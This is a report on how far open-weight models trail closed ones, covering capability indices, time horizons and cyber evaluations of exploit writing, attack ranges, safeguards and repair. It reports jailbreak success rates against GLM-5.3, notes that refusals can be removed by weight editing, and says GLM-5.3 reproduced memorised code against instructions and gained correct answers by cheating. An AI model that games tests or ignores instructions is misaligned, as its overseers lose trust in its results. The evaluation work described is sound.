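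The research group Epoch AI applies the same idea to whole benchmarks in its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). Each benchmark has a difficulty and a slope, which describes how quickly scores rise with ability. GPT-5 scores 150 on the index, and the original GPT-4 about 126. To estimate the uncertainty, Epoch AI recalculates the index on random samples of its benchmark scores and checks how much the models' results vary. They vary quite a lot. For example, Kimi K2.6 scores 151.6, with an interval from 148.4 to 159.3.

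### Reading a lag off two curves

Plotting these numbers against release dates gives two stepped lines, one for the best closed model so far and one for the best open model so far. Each line stays flat until a better model comes out. The vertical distance between the lines on a given day is the gap in ability. The horizontal distance is the lag, which is how long ago the closed line first reached the open line's current height.

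An open model usually scores between two successive closed models, so the measured lag depends on which of the two is used. Moonshot's Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, has an ECI score between those of GPT-5 (150.0, August 2025) and Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, November 2025). The lag is 8.4 months counting from GPT-5, which Kimi had just passed, and 5 months counting from Gemini 3 Pro, which it had not reached. It would be even shorter if a difference of two points counted as a tie, because the count would then start at the release of the first clearly better closed model.

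The estimated lag also depends on the day it is measured. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts from the first day a public closed model matched or beat the open model's score. Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind Claude Fable 5.1 when Moonshot published the weights on 4 November. By 3 December the lag had grown to 93 days, because Kimi's score was unchanged and no better open model had come out. Moonshot had announced the model in October, and counting only up to the announcement would make the lag 60 days at most.

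### Estimates from October 2025 to December 2026

Epoch AI, CAISI and Raschka have each published estimates of the lag. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026), by Cloutier, Kan and colleagues with the research firm SemiAnalysis, and Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) also give estimates. A further comparison, from spring 2026, separates nine public benchmarks from eight private ones.

| Date | Source | Comparison | Lag |
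|---|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2023 | 3 months |
| Spring 2026 | 17-benchmark comparison | public tests | 4–6 months |
| | | private tests | 8–10 months |
| May 2026 | CAISI | DeepSeek V4 Pro, five fields | about 8 months |
| May 2026 | Epoch AI | ECI, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| July 2026 | CAISI | GLM-5.2, similar to GPT-5.2 | 6 months between releases |
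| August 2026 | Cloutier and colleagues | Kimi K2.6 passing Claude Opus 4.5 on agent tasks | 4.8 months |
| | | GLM-5.2 passing GPT-5.2 on agent tasks | 6 months |
| September 2026 | Mozilla | length of tasks completed | about 4.4 months |
| December 2026 | Raschka | Kimi K3.1 Pro, general index | 64 days at release, 93 days on 3 December |
| | | Amazon's Ergo, the leading US open model | 175 days at release |

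The rise in Epoch AI's estimate from three months in October to four in May is weak evidence that open models fell further behind. The detailed calculation behind the October figure gave 3.5 months, with a 90% interval from 1.1 to 5.3, so four months is well within it. Epoch AI also noted that it could not yet score some new open models, such as gpt-oss-120b, which probably made the gap at that time look too large. The method also changed, from averaging the distance between the curves across levels of ability to averaging it day by day from 1 January to 28 May.

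The October average also combines periods with very different lags. DeepSeek-V2 took about 14 months to catch up with GPT-4. In the summer of 2024, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was statistically level with the best closed model, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, until OpenAI released its first reasoning models that September.

Both Epoch AI estimates count a statistical tie as catching up. In the May estimate, an open model had caught up if it beat the closed one in at least 5% of the random samples. When Epoch AI required the open model's score to be strictly higher, the lag grew from four months to six. The average gap in ability was 8 points (90% interval 7 to 11), about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. This average soon goes out of date because one strong release can change the gap. Mozilla put the gap at 5 points on 1 September.

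CAISI doesn't give a margin of error in months for its eight-month estimate, but a rough one can be estimated from its scores. V4 Pro performed about as well as GPT-5, and GPT-5.5 came out eight and a half months after GPT-5 and scored 460 points higher than V4 Pro. That is a gain of about 54 points a month, so an error of 28 points equals roughly two weeks. Random error is therefore a small part of the uncertainty in CAISI's estimate, and the choice of tests probably matters much more.

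The difference of about two months between CAISI's two results may not mean that open models had narrowed the gap, because its July benchmarks left out ARC-AGI-2, one of the tests on which V4 Pro had done badly. CAISI also compares American models with Chinese ones, not closed models with open ones, although the strongest Chinese models it tested were open.

Cloutier and colleagues give the estimate that most closely reflects coding ability, based on Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE and two tests of research and office work. They found that GLM-5.2 passed GPT-5.2 six months after GPT-5.2's release. CAISI matched the same two models using mostly different tests, so the six-month figure for GLM-5.2 is fairly solid.

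### Public and private tests

The choice of tests can change the estimated lag by several months. DeepSeek V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which had come out two months earlier, on the benchmarks DeepSeek reported, but it was eight months behind on CAISI's own suite.

The 17-benchmark comparison found a similar pattern across many models. For each benchmark, the researchers set a series of score thresholds, usually five percentage points apart, and measured the time between the first closed model crossing each threshold and the first open model doing so. For example, OpenAI's o1-preview crossed several thresholds on 12 September 2024 and DeepSeek-R1 crossed them on 20 January 2025, a lag of 4.3 months. About 110 such measurements produced the ranges of 4 to 6 months on public tests and 8 to 10 months on private ones.

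Contamination and training to the test would explain why open models do worse on private questions, but the comparison doesn't separate them from other causes. All the tests classed as reasoning were private, so open models may just be weaker at reasoning. Some testers also ran open models through outside hosting companies to keep their questions secret, and a faulty set-up at those companies could have lowered the scores. Closed developers had some access to the questions on two of the private benchmarks, which could have raised their models' scores. The true difference in lag between public and private tests may therefore be smaller than four months.

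Epoch AI accepts that private tests tend to show a larger gap and lists this as a reason its own estimate may be too low. The lag also depends on the skill being tested. Barry, in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, estimates a lag of 6 to 7 months for cyber ability alone.

### Whether the lag is shrinking

Cloutier and colleagues argue that open models catch up twice as fast in each new era. They divide the history of language models into three eras and measure how long open models took to match the first leading closed model of each. In the first era, Llama 3.1 405B passed GPT-3.5 Turbo in July 2024, nearly 17 months after OpenAI released that model to developers. In the second, an updated DeepSeek-R1 matched o1-preview in 8.5 months. In the third, Kimi K2.6 passed Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.8 months.

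Three points chosen with hindsight are weak evidence of a trend, and the last depends on which model opened the third era. Cloutier and colleagues chose Opus 4.5 because users found it reliable, although GPT-5.2, released 17 days later, did better on their tests. Open models took six months to pass GPT-5.2, well over half of 8.5 months. Cloutier and colleagues also say Kimi K3 may beat Fable 5 on their combined score, but they still prefer Fable for daily work.

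Other series show no steady decline. Raschka's estimates of the lag at release are 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B in 2024, 130 for DeepSeek-R1, 95 for Kimi K3, 64 for Kimi K3.1 Pro and 175 for Ergo. In the 17-benchmark comparison, the gap was smallest around DeepSeek-R1's release in January 2025 and has grown since.

A forecast from June 2026 shows the risk of extending one of these lines. Dborin (2026), in *Prediction*, fitted a straight line to the lag on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a widely used combined score, and found that the lag would reach zero on 3 December 2026. Dborin didn't take the date very seriously, because the average lag across 18 benchmarks had stayed almost flat at just under five months. On that date, Raschka published an estimate based on another Artificial Analysis index, which put the best open model three months behind.

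### Models that developers have not released

All these estimates count from the day a closed model became available, but its developer had it earlier. The lag between finished models is

lag between releases + closed developer's delay − open developer's delay,

where each delay is the time from the end of training to release. Lambert thinks Z.ai probably releases a model within days of finishing it, while OpenAI and Anthropic take months. That gives Chinese developers extra time to improve their models before the comparison is made. Lambert considers this probably the largest reason they stay near the frontier, and thinks OpenAI and Anthropic very likely have far better models internally.

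Companies seldom publish when a model finished training, so the size of the correction is uncertain. Cloutier and colleagues report that OpenAI finished training GPT-4 218 days before releasing it. For Anthropic's Mythos, they assume that training ended in mid-February 2026, 114 days before the public release of Fable 5, a model of the same class. Ergo's lag behind Fable 5 was 175 days. Adding 114 days makes the lag 289 days, or nine and a half months, minus however long Amazon held Ergo before releasing it.

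Cloutier and colleagues reply that long delays also occurred in the past, so such delays can't explain why open models now catch up faster. This is a fair defence of the trend they report, but it doesn't make the present lag shorter.

The estimated lag also depends on what counts as a release. Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview in April 2026, two months before the public could use Fable 5. Raschka counts only publicly available models. Epoch AI leaves out models without enough public test results, and says this may make its estimate too low.

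Open developers have started to hold weights back too, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 and GLM-5.4. Longer delays would increase the measured lag even if open developers trained their models as quickly as before.

The lag between releases is what matters to someone choosing a model today, because nobody outside a company can use its unreleased models. The lag between finished models better measures how far apart the developers are.

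### The same lag, a larger gap

A lag in months doesn't measure how much better the leading models are. That depends on how fast they are improving, which METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, tracks by the length of task they can complete. According to its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, METR estimates how long a human expert needs for each task, then fits a curve to each model's results, with the chance of success falling as tasks get longer. The model's time horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. The curve has the same shape as the one in item response theory, with human working time in place of difficulty.

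*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that time horizons on METR's tasks, which are largely software work, now double about every 3.6 months. From 2019 to 2025, they doubled about every seven months, according to METR (January 2026).

If time horizons double every D months and open models trail by L months, closed models can handle tasks

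2^(L/D)

times as long. With a seven-month lag and a doubling time of 3.6 months, the ratio is 2^(7/3.6) ≈ 3.8. Under the older trend, the same seven months meant a ratio of exactly 2.

| Lag | Ratio if horizons double every 7 months | Ratio if they double every 3.6 months |
|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| 4 months | 1.5 | 2.2 |
| 7 months | 2.0 | 3.8 |
| 10 months | 2.7 | 6.9 |

These ratios are illustrative and assume that open models follow the same path as closed models with a fixed lag. METR did not measure them, and its direct evidence on open models is older. In 2025, it found that DeepSeek's mid-2025 models performed about as well as frontier models from late 2024.

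Even when the ratio between two models' time horizons stays constant, the difference in hours keeps growing. Kinniment and colleagues found time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks. On the trend of doubling every 3.6 months, a model seven months behind would manage about 7 hours, a difference of 20 hours. After another 3.6 months, the horizons would be 54 and 14 hours, a difference of 40 hours.

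Mozilla made a similar calculation from METR's earlier data. It combined a 4.4-month lag with a 5.5-month doubling time for closed models, which implies that their horizons are 1.74 times as long as those of open models. It also found that open models' horizons were doubling faster, every 3.9 months. At those rates open models would catch up in about 11 months, but the 3.6-month doubling time that METR reported in November is shorter than either. Mozilla, which campaigns for open AI, calls its calculation a "simplified reproduction".

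Ratios this small are also hard to distinguish from measurement error. In METR's January update, the upper limit for Opus 4.5's time horizon was 2.3 times the central estimate. Only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours had measured human completion times, and METR estimated the rest.

The lag in months is still the more useful number for a particular task, such as a repair that takes an expert six hours. If open models are seven months behind closed ones, an open one will be able to do that repair about seven months after a closed one could, however fast both are improving. By then, closed models will be handling much longer tasks.

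## Laboratory tests of offensive and defensive cyber capability

The developer of a closed model that can write exploits can decide who uses it and watch what they do, but nobody can do that once an open-weight model has the same ability. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, therefore treats the lag between closed and open models as time in which defenders can use the best closed models to fix weaknesses. AISI, CAISI and several private groups measured the lag in 2026. Open models came close to closed ones at finding known flaws, but were much weaker at turning flaws into complete exploits and at carrying out long attacks.

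### From repairing code to breaking it

To fix a bug in an unfamiliar project, a programmer has to read other people's code, work out what it does with unusual input, run it, and try again when the first idea fails. Finding a vulnerability involves nearly the same steps. According to KrASIA, Z.ai's coding environments train GLM-5.3 to find a problem, change the code and check the result. Writing an exploit follows a similar loop, and a program can check the result there too, by testing whether the exploit gains control of the target.

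Tests need to measure four kinds of security work separately. Suppose an image viewer sets aside memory for 100 pixels, then loads 200 from a file without checking whether they fit. Finding the flaw means noticing the missing check. Exploiting it means building a file that makes the viewer run an attacker's instructions instead of just crashing. An attack on a whole network might use that exploit as one of dozens of steps between the first machine and the data the attacker wants. Repairing the flaw means adding the check without breaking the viewer for ordinary images.

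In spring 2026, Anthropic described Claude Opus 4.6 as far better at identifying and fixing vulnerabilities than at exploiting them. The model had found flaws in the part of Firefox that runs JavaScript, but it turned them into working exploits only twice in several hundred attempts. Its successor, Claude Mythos Preview, was much better at exploitation. According to *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026), Anthropic was most worried that Mythos Preview could both use a flaw to gain limited power over a program and combine several such powers into a complete attack.

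### AISI's narrow tasks and simulated network

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro with earlier closed models. The first part used 70 tasks, each testing a specific skill such as finding a flaw in a website or working out what a compiled program does. AISI grades the tasks by the experience a person would need to solve them. Eighteen suit someone with a technical background but little security knowledge, 25 suit an apprentice, 19 a practitioner with three to ten years' experience, and eight an expert with more than ten. Each model had five attempts per task and up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt.

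At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 performed about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which had come out four months earlier. V4 Pro matched Claude Opus 4.5, which was five months older. In AISI's internal tests, open models released between January and September 2025 had lagged closed ones by 6 to 10 months.

The second part used The Last Ones, a cyber range that simulates a company network of about 20 machines. The full attack takes 32 steps from first access to the final goal, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. AISI ran each model ten times with a limit of 100 million tokens per run. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled, getting about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. V4 Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which came out seven months earlier and wasn't a frontier model even then.

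The longer lag on the range fits the pattern in ordinary coding, where open models do worse on long tasks. AISI gives the range result less weight than the narrow-task result because it has fewer ranges than tasks. A stall at step 11 is also hard to interpret, because the model may not know how to get past that step or may have lost track of a plan that had already run for hours.

Open models were much cheaper to run at their developers' advertised prices:

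| Open model | Closed model | Cost of a full range run | Cost per narrow task |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | Opus 4.6 | $46 against $85 | $6.12 against $15.17 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.5 | $1.19 against $85 | $0.28 against $12.50 |

(The last column covers only tasks that both models solved on every attempt.)

Someone could run V4 Pro on the range about 71 times for the price of one Opus 4.5 run. If failures were mostly due to chance, the extra attempts would greatly help an attacker, who needs only one success. They would help much less if the model got stuck in the same place every time, which V4 Pro's low average on the range gives some reason to expect.

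AISI thinks it probably underestimated the open models slightly, because it made no special effort to find the prompts and settings that suit them best. But the range overstates how well models would do against a well-defended company, because no defenders respond to the attack and models aren't penalised for setting off alarms that would get a real intruder caught.

### CAISI's tests of GLM-5.2

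CAISI reached the same estimate in the same month with different tests, rating GLM-5.2's cyber ability as similar to Opus 4.6's. It also found that GLM-5.2 was far behind newer closed models on two benchmarks.

ExploitBench, from Carnegie Mellon University researchers, measures only how well a model can exploit flaws. It uses 41 recent flaws in V8, the part of Google's Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. The model receives a vulnerable copy of V8 and the official fix, so it doesn't have to discover the flaw. It then tries to build the most powerful exploit it can. The test program checks for 16 achievements per flaw, from reaching the faulty code to reading and changing memory to running any code the attacker chooses. The score is the share of achievements reached, so a model can earn points without producing a usable attack.

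CTF-Archive has 285 hard "capture the flag" problems, in which a player has to break into a deliberately vulnerable program to retrieve a secret piece of text. The scores are percentages with standard errors:

| Model | ExploitBench | CTF-Archive |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 (open) | 21.4 ± 0.9 | 39.3 ± 2.9 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 38.1 ± 1.1 | 48.4 ± 3.0 |
| GPT-5.5 | 40.7 ± 1.1 | 70.5 ± 2.7 |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 57.2 ± 1.1 | 65.6 ± 2.8 |

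GLM-5.2 reached about 140 of the 656 possible achievements on ExploitBench, and Mythos Preview reached about 375. A four-month lag can produce a gap this wide because closed models improved unusually fast in those months. For the same reason, AISI warns that it can't predict from its estimate whether the next open models will repeat the jump that Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 made in April.

As in its coding tests, CAISI switched off the closed models' outer layer of safeguards. The public versions of Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 have those safeguards on, so the scores are a poor guide to what an ordinary attacker gets from them. For that attacker, the gap between the open model and the closed ones would be smaller than in the table, and the open model might be more useful on some tasks.

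### Kimi K3 and the same range

AISI and CAISI tested the next strong open model together. UK AISI and CAISI's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found that Moonshot's model was better than GLM-5.2 and well behind the best American ones:

| Measure | GLM-5.2 | Kimi K3 | Best US models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average step reached on The Last Ones, out of 32 | 11 | 17 | 28.5 |
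| ExploitBench score | 24% | 32% | – |
| ExploitBench flaws with full code execution, out of 41 | – | 0 | 20 on average |

The last row is the clearest sign of a gap in exploitation. Full code execution, the most serious outcome, means that the attacker can make the target run any program. Kimi K3 earned nearly a third of the available points but never achieved full code execution in 41 independent tries. Its true success rate could still be as high as about 7%, since a model with that rate would fail all 41 tries about 5% of the time. Even 7% would be far below the closed models' rate of nearly half.

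Kimi K3 completed the whole range in one of its ten runs, while the two most reliable closed models completed it in six and seven out of ten. Without its one success, Kimi K3's average would have been about step 15. UK AISI and CAISI conclude that the model can attack small, weakly defended company systems on its own when directed to and given initial access. If the one-in-ten rate is right, an attacker who could repeat the attack freely would need about seven runs with Kimi K3 for an even chance of at least one success. But ten runs are too few to estimate the rate reliably, and repeated failed attacks on a real network would probably alert its owner.

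The joint assessment is preliminary. Because of the way Kimi K3 was hosted, the two institutes ran only some of their usual tests, and they estimated its overall cyber ability from ExploitBench alone.

### GLM-5.3 in outside tests

Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 less than a month after Kimi K3 came out. In an assessment published on 17 September, CAISI called GLM-5.3 the most cyber-capable open-weight model to date. CAISI put it about four months behind leading American systems, according to AsiaOne's *Chinese AI model carries out complex cyberattacks in controlled tests, researchers say* (2026).

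Anthropic's *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer et al., 2026) followed on 29 September. It compared GLM-5.3 with Mythos Preview, the model that Anthropic had restricted in April because of its skill at writing exploits. GLM-5.3 produced 50 working exploits in 410 attempts (12.2%), and Mythos Preview produced 56 (13.7%). If the attempts were independent, the standard error on this 1.5-point difference would be about 2.3 points, so the test can't show which model is better.

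Anthropic competes with Z.ai, and both findings favour Anthropic. The finding that an open rival caught up in five months makes its decision to restrict Mythos Preview look necessary, and the finding that the rival lacks safeguards makes Anthropic's product look more responsible. However, other evidence also suggests that the two models have similar capability. Z.ai reported 54.4% for GLM-5.3 on ExploitBench, and CAISI had measured 57.2% for Mythos Preview, although the two used different set-ups.

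Mythos Preview was no longer Anthropic's best model by then. Near-parity with it shows how much open models had improved since April, but doesn't show how far they trailed the closed models available in September.

The security company Irregular tests models on longer attacks with CyScenarioBench, a set of multi-stage scenarios based on real incidents. The model has to choose a route, carry out steps that depend on one another and recover when one fails. At the end of 2025, every model with published results scored zero. Irregular's *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* reports that Kimi K3 was the first open-weight model to complete a scenario. GLM-5.2 had often managed the early stages but had never finished a whole scenario.

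GLM-5.3 completed three of 13 scenarios at least once (Pogorelec, 2026, *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers*). OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra completed nine of ten in a separate assessment. The scenarios weren't identical, so the two rates aren't directly comparable, but this is unlikely to explain the whole gap.

Irregular attributes the remaining gap more to reliability than to security knowledge. Kimi K3 solved several short tasks that required breaking encryption or exploiting a browser, but the best closed models are better at keeping a long operation coherent, adapting after setbacks and turning partial progress into a confirmed result. That matches AISI's finding that GLM-5.2 kept up with Opus 4.6 for 11 steps and then stopped.

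### Epoch AI's cyber lag and the Firefox test

In October Epoch AI applied its capabilities index to cyber tests alone. GLM-5.3 ranked first among open-weight models, at the level closed models had reached 6 to 7 months earlier. That is two or three months more than CAISI's estimate for the same model:

| Tester | Open model | Basis | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| AISI, 2025 | several | internal tests | 6–10 months |
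| AISI, July 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | narrow tasks | 5 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | narrow tasks | 4 months |
| | | cyber range | just under 7 months |
| CAISI, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 | combined cyber score | 4 months |
| CAISI, September 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber assessment | about 4 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | cyber index | 6–7 months |

The two estimates for GLM-5.3 may differ only because they start counting from different dates. If the model is slightly weaker than Mythos Preview, as the exploit tests suggest, the last closed models it has clearly passed are those of February 2026, such as Opus 4.6. The gap to August is a little over six months counted from February, or a little over four counted from Mythos Preview's limited release in April. Barry also used a different set of tests from CAISI's, which could explain the difference by itself.

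AISI's estimate of how far open-weight models trail closed ones shrank between 2025 and July 2026, at least on the narrow tasks. But the lag hasn't declined steadily across the estimates, since Epoch AI's figure for October is as long as the lower end of AISI's 2025 range.

Epoch AI's second October report tested an attack on current software. Open-source browsers such as Firefox publish the code of a security fix before users receive the update, so anyone can read the fix and learn something about the flaw while every user still has the vulnerable version. Epoch AI gave such fixes to GLM-5.3, which turned them into working exploits for six Firefox releases at a cost of roughly $1,000 each. The exploits were "one-click", meaning that a victim would only have to open a link.

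Like ExploitBench, the task supplies the fix, so it doesn't test whether GLM-5.3 could have found the flaws unaided. But the targets were real releases of a major browser, and a small criminal group could afford the cost. In July, Kimi K3 did not achieve full code execution on any of ExploitBench's 41 flaws in a rival browser's code. The two tests differ in too many ways for us to measure the improvement, but open models evidently got much better at writing exploits over the summer.

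### A small gap at finding flaws, a large one at exploiting them

Z.ai published three cyber benchmarks for GLM-5.3, which together show where it is level with closed models and where it isn't. CyberGym has 1,507 tasks based on known flaws. The model has to produce an input that triggers the flaw, which proves that it has located the faulty code. ExploitGym starts from such an input and asks for a working exploit. Center for AI Safety's *ExploitGym and ExploitBench* describes both exploit benchmarks as measures of whether a model can turn a known vulnerability into an attack with a specific goal. These are the figures from Z.ai's model card:

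| Model | CyberGym | ExploitBench | ExploitGym, 2 hours | ExploitGym, 6 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.2 | 77.2% | 24.4% | 29 tasks | 39 tasks |
| Kimi K3 | 80.0% | 32.2% | 36 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 84.5% | 54.4% | 105 | 130 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 78.1% | 40.0% | 80 | 120 |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | 78.0% | 181 | 247 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 83.6% | 76.5% | 216 | 293 |

The card lists the figures for Anthropic's best model under the name Fable 5. Reuters reporters Baptista and Chen say they are for Mythos 5, a version of Fable 5 without its cyber safeguards. Anthropic gives Mythos 5 only to organisations it has vetted.

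GLM-5.3 beats the older Opus 4.8 on all three benchmarks. It also has the highest CyberGym score in the table, ahead of Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol by less than a point. On ExploitBench it trails those two models by more than 20 points, and in six hours on ExploitGym it completed about half as many tasks as Mythos 5. Outside tests support Z.ai's ExploitBench figures. In the joint assessment by AISI and CAISI, Kimi K3 scored 32% and GLM-5.2 scored 24%, almost exactly what Z.ai reports, and CAISI's figure for Opus 4.8 is within two points of Z.ai's.

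Z.ai's time limits probably made Kimi K3 look worse on ExploitGym than it is. The limits take into account how fast each model writes, which Z.ai took to be 115 tokens a second for GLM-5.3 and 40 for Kimi K3. In two hours, GLM-5.3 could write at most 828,000 tokens and Kimi K3 only 288,000, so Kimi K3 would need nearly six hours to write as much as GLM-5.3 does in two. When Kimi K3 gets about six hours and GLM-5.3 gets two, GLM-5.3 leads by 105 tasks to 70, compared with 105 to 36 when both get two hours.

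Other evidence also suggests that the gap in finding flaws is small, at least when the task is well defined. According to SecureWorld's *Alert*, the security company Semgrep found that GLM-5.2 was roughly in the same range as Claude Mythos at detecting vulnerabilities. GLM-5.2 was far behind, however, in CAISI's exploit test.

Finding an unknown flaw in a large program is harder than any of these tasks. Cornelißen points out that CyberGym does not measure discovery, and that when its developers searched for new flaws, people checked 759 crashes and confirmed nine vulnerabilities. Irregular's FrontierCyber suite tests open-ended research on real targets. Kimi K3 made progress there but confirmed no vulnerability with a real security impact.

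Memorised code may also inflate models' scores at finding flaws. Irregular planted flaws in open-source code and asked GLM-5.3 to find them. Pogorelec reports that in roughly 80% of the successful runs Irregular examined, the model had reconstructed some of the original code from memory. A model that remembers the original can spot a planted flaw by noticing what has changed, but this doesn't work for flaws that were in the original code. Sometimes the remembered code only confirmed a flaw the model had already found, and Irregular saw closed models do the same, so memory doesn't necessarily favour open ones.

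In another Irregular test, GLM-5.3 repeatedly wrote out code from memory even though the instructions prohibited it. Z.ai and CAIS cut off internet access to stop models from looking up answers, but this can't stop a model from reproducing code it has memorized.

### Did coding training produce the cyber gains?

GLM-5.3 has the same base model as GLM-5.2, so post-training must have produced the rise in its ExploitBench score from 24.4% to 54.4%. Japan's AI Safety Institute independently confirmed the improvement, reporting on 30 October that GLM-5.3's ability to develop exploits was more than double its predecessor's, according to 日本時事新聞's *中国製の公開AI「GLM-5.3」、攻撃コードの能力が前モデルの2倍超 IPAのAI安全機関が評価* (2026).

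Z.ai calls the new ability "emergent" and says it developed faster than expected as post-training grew, though the company trained the model on security work as well as coding. GLM-5.3 practised finding vulnerabilities in controlled environments, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). DeepLearning.AI's *GLM-5.3 Makes Cybersecurity Gains* also reports that Z.ai deliberately added flaw-finding data and environments, and that the surprise was how much the model improved at building exploits.

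The pattern of gains gives some support to the idea that skill carried over. CyberGym rose least, even in terms of odds, although it is the closest to practice at finding flaws and should have risen most if that practice were the main cause. GLM-5.3's odds of success were 1.6 times GLM-5.2's on CyberGym and about 3.7 times on ExploitBench, compared with 2.4 times on the coding benchmark DeepSWE and 3.1 times on another, SWE-Marathon. The exploit gain is about as large as the gains in long coding work, as one would expect if both came mainly from better persistence and debugging. The calculation is rough, because ExploitBench gives partial credit and some CyberGym tasks may be nearly impossible.

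Practice at finding flaws could also have taught the model most of what it needed to exploit them, since both require close attention to how a program handles memory. Z.ai hasn't published a list of its training environments, so outsiders can't rule out that some included exploitation. Z.ai could settle the question by repeating the post-training from the same base without any security tasks and running ExploitBench again. Outsiders have GLM-5.3's weights but not its training environments, so they would need to build their own.

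Kimi K3 matched GLM-5.3 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, DeepSWE and NL2Repo and beat it on SWE-Marathon, but scored 22 points lower on ExploitBench. Strong coding ability alone evidently doesn't guarantee strong exploitation ability. The most likely explanation is that GLM-5.3 gained much of its ability from general coding training and learned to apply it to exploitation through training in the security environments.

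### How well the safeguards held

Developers can train an open-weight model to refuse harmful requests, but they can't monitor someone who runs it on a private server. Those refusals are therefore most of the remaining protection against misuse, and how often a model refuses depends heavily on the wording of the request.

CAISI tested GLM-5.2 with 30 requests that stated a malicious or unauthorised purpose. The model refused most of them, even when CAISI used the most effective of 30 public jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get past a model's refusals. The jailbreaks also often made its answers less detailed. But the model never refused during ten ExploitBench tasks of up to 300 turns each. Defensive researchers also build exploits, so a request without an openly criminal purpose gives little basis for refusal.

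In tests by other groups, models rarely refused offensive cyber tasks. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, reported that GLM-5.2 refused none of its tasks, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting exploits or network attacks in tests by AISI and CAISI, and GLM-5.3 refused none of Irregular's 13 scenarios. DeepSeek V4 Pro occasionally refused one of AISI's narrow tasks, but not often enough to affect the results.

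Fasano and colleagues used simple techniques to get past GLM-5.3's safeguards in 64% to 100% of their simulated tests. The same techniques failed against Claude models with their safeguards on. Anthropic chose both the techniques and the comparison, and it could have prepared Claude for attacks that its staff knew about. The difference is probably still real, because separate programs check requests and answers in the public version of Claude, while a downloaded copy of GLM-5.3 has no such checks unless its user installs them.

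These figures cover only prompts. CAISI notes that people who run an open-weight model themselves can also remove its refusals by changing the weights, so even a model that withstood every prompt would offer little protection against a determined attacker with some technical skill. Z.ai's two-week delay gave it time to test and strengthen GLM-5.3's safeguards, but the September and October results suggest that this work did little to prevent misuse.

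### Repairing flaws

The 2026 evaluations test attack much more than repair. AISI's narrow tasks and range, CAISI's cyber benchmarks and Irregular's scenarios all score a model on breaking something, and none of them tests whether it can fix a vulnerable program.

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. In the final, seven teams' systems worked without human help on large open-source projects in which the organisers had planted flaws. Together they found 54 of the planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and produced patches for 11 of them. An average task cost about $152. The systems combined language models with conventional tools for testing programs, and Anthropic, Google and OpenAI donated credits for their models. The final therefore showed that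 automated repair works, but not how well open-weight models do it.

BountyBench, published in 2025 by researchers at Stanford and elsewhere, tested AI agents on exploiting and patching flaws in the same real systems. OpenAI's Codex CLI, running the company's o3 model, patched 90% of the flaws and exploited 47.5%. Claude Code patched 87.5% and exploited 57.5%. Other agents, which ran open models such as DeepSeek-R1 or closed ones in a simpler harness, patched between 25% and 60%. The two commercial agents were much better at defence than at attack. The difference in harness makes it hard to compare open models with closed ones, and all of these models are now well over a year old.

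A security patch is also difficult to score. It has to stop the exploit and keep the program working, but a model can pass a weak test by deleting the feature that contained the flaw. Even a patch that keeps the feature may block only the input used in the test and leave a similar route open. SWE-bench's tests can also accept incomplete fixes.

SWE-bench-style scores are the best recent hint of how well open models would repair security flaws, because such repair mostly means changing existing code without breaking it. Open models have nearly matched closed ones on SWE-bench Verified, though contamination makes that result unreliable. On SWE-rebench's fresh tasks, GLM-5 was close behind Opus 4.6 in February but not in January. If security repair follows ordinary repair, the gap between open and closed models in security repair is probably closer to their small gap in finding flaws than to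 their large gap in exploiting them. Testing this would be fairly easy, because ExploitBench already has 41 vulnerable copies of V8 with their official fixes. A tester could withhold each fix, ask the model to write its own, and run known exploits against the result.

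## Evidence from real use: adoption, attacks and defence

Laboratory tests measure what a model can do when skilled people run it on good hardware. A model's effect on real security also depends on who can run it, what they use it for and whether defenders have something as good. The evidence is patchy because attackers seldom describe their tools, but it includes several well-documented attacks and one detailed account of an open model used in defence.

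### Who can run a large open model

Z.ai's GLM-5 models have roughly 750 billion parameters. At one byte per parameter, the weights take up about 750 gigabytes of memory, and the model needs more to store the conversation. A server with eight NVIDIA H200 chips has enough memory, at 1,128 gigabytes. Few individuals can afford such a server, but cloud companies rent them by the hour.

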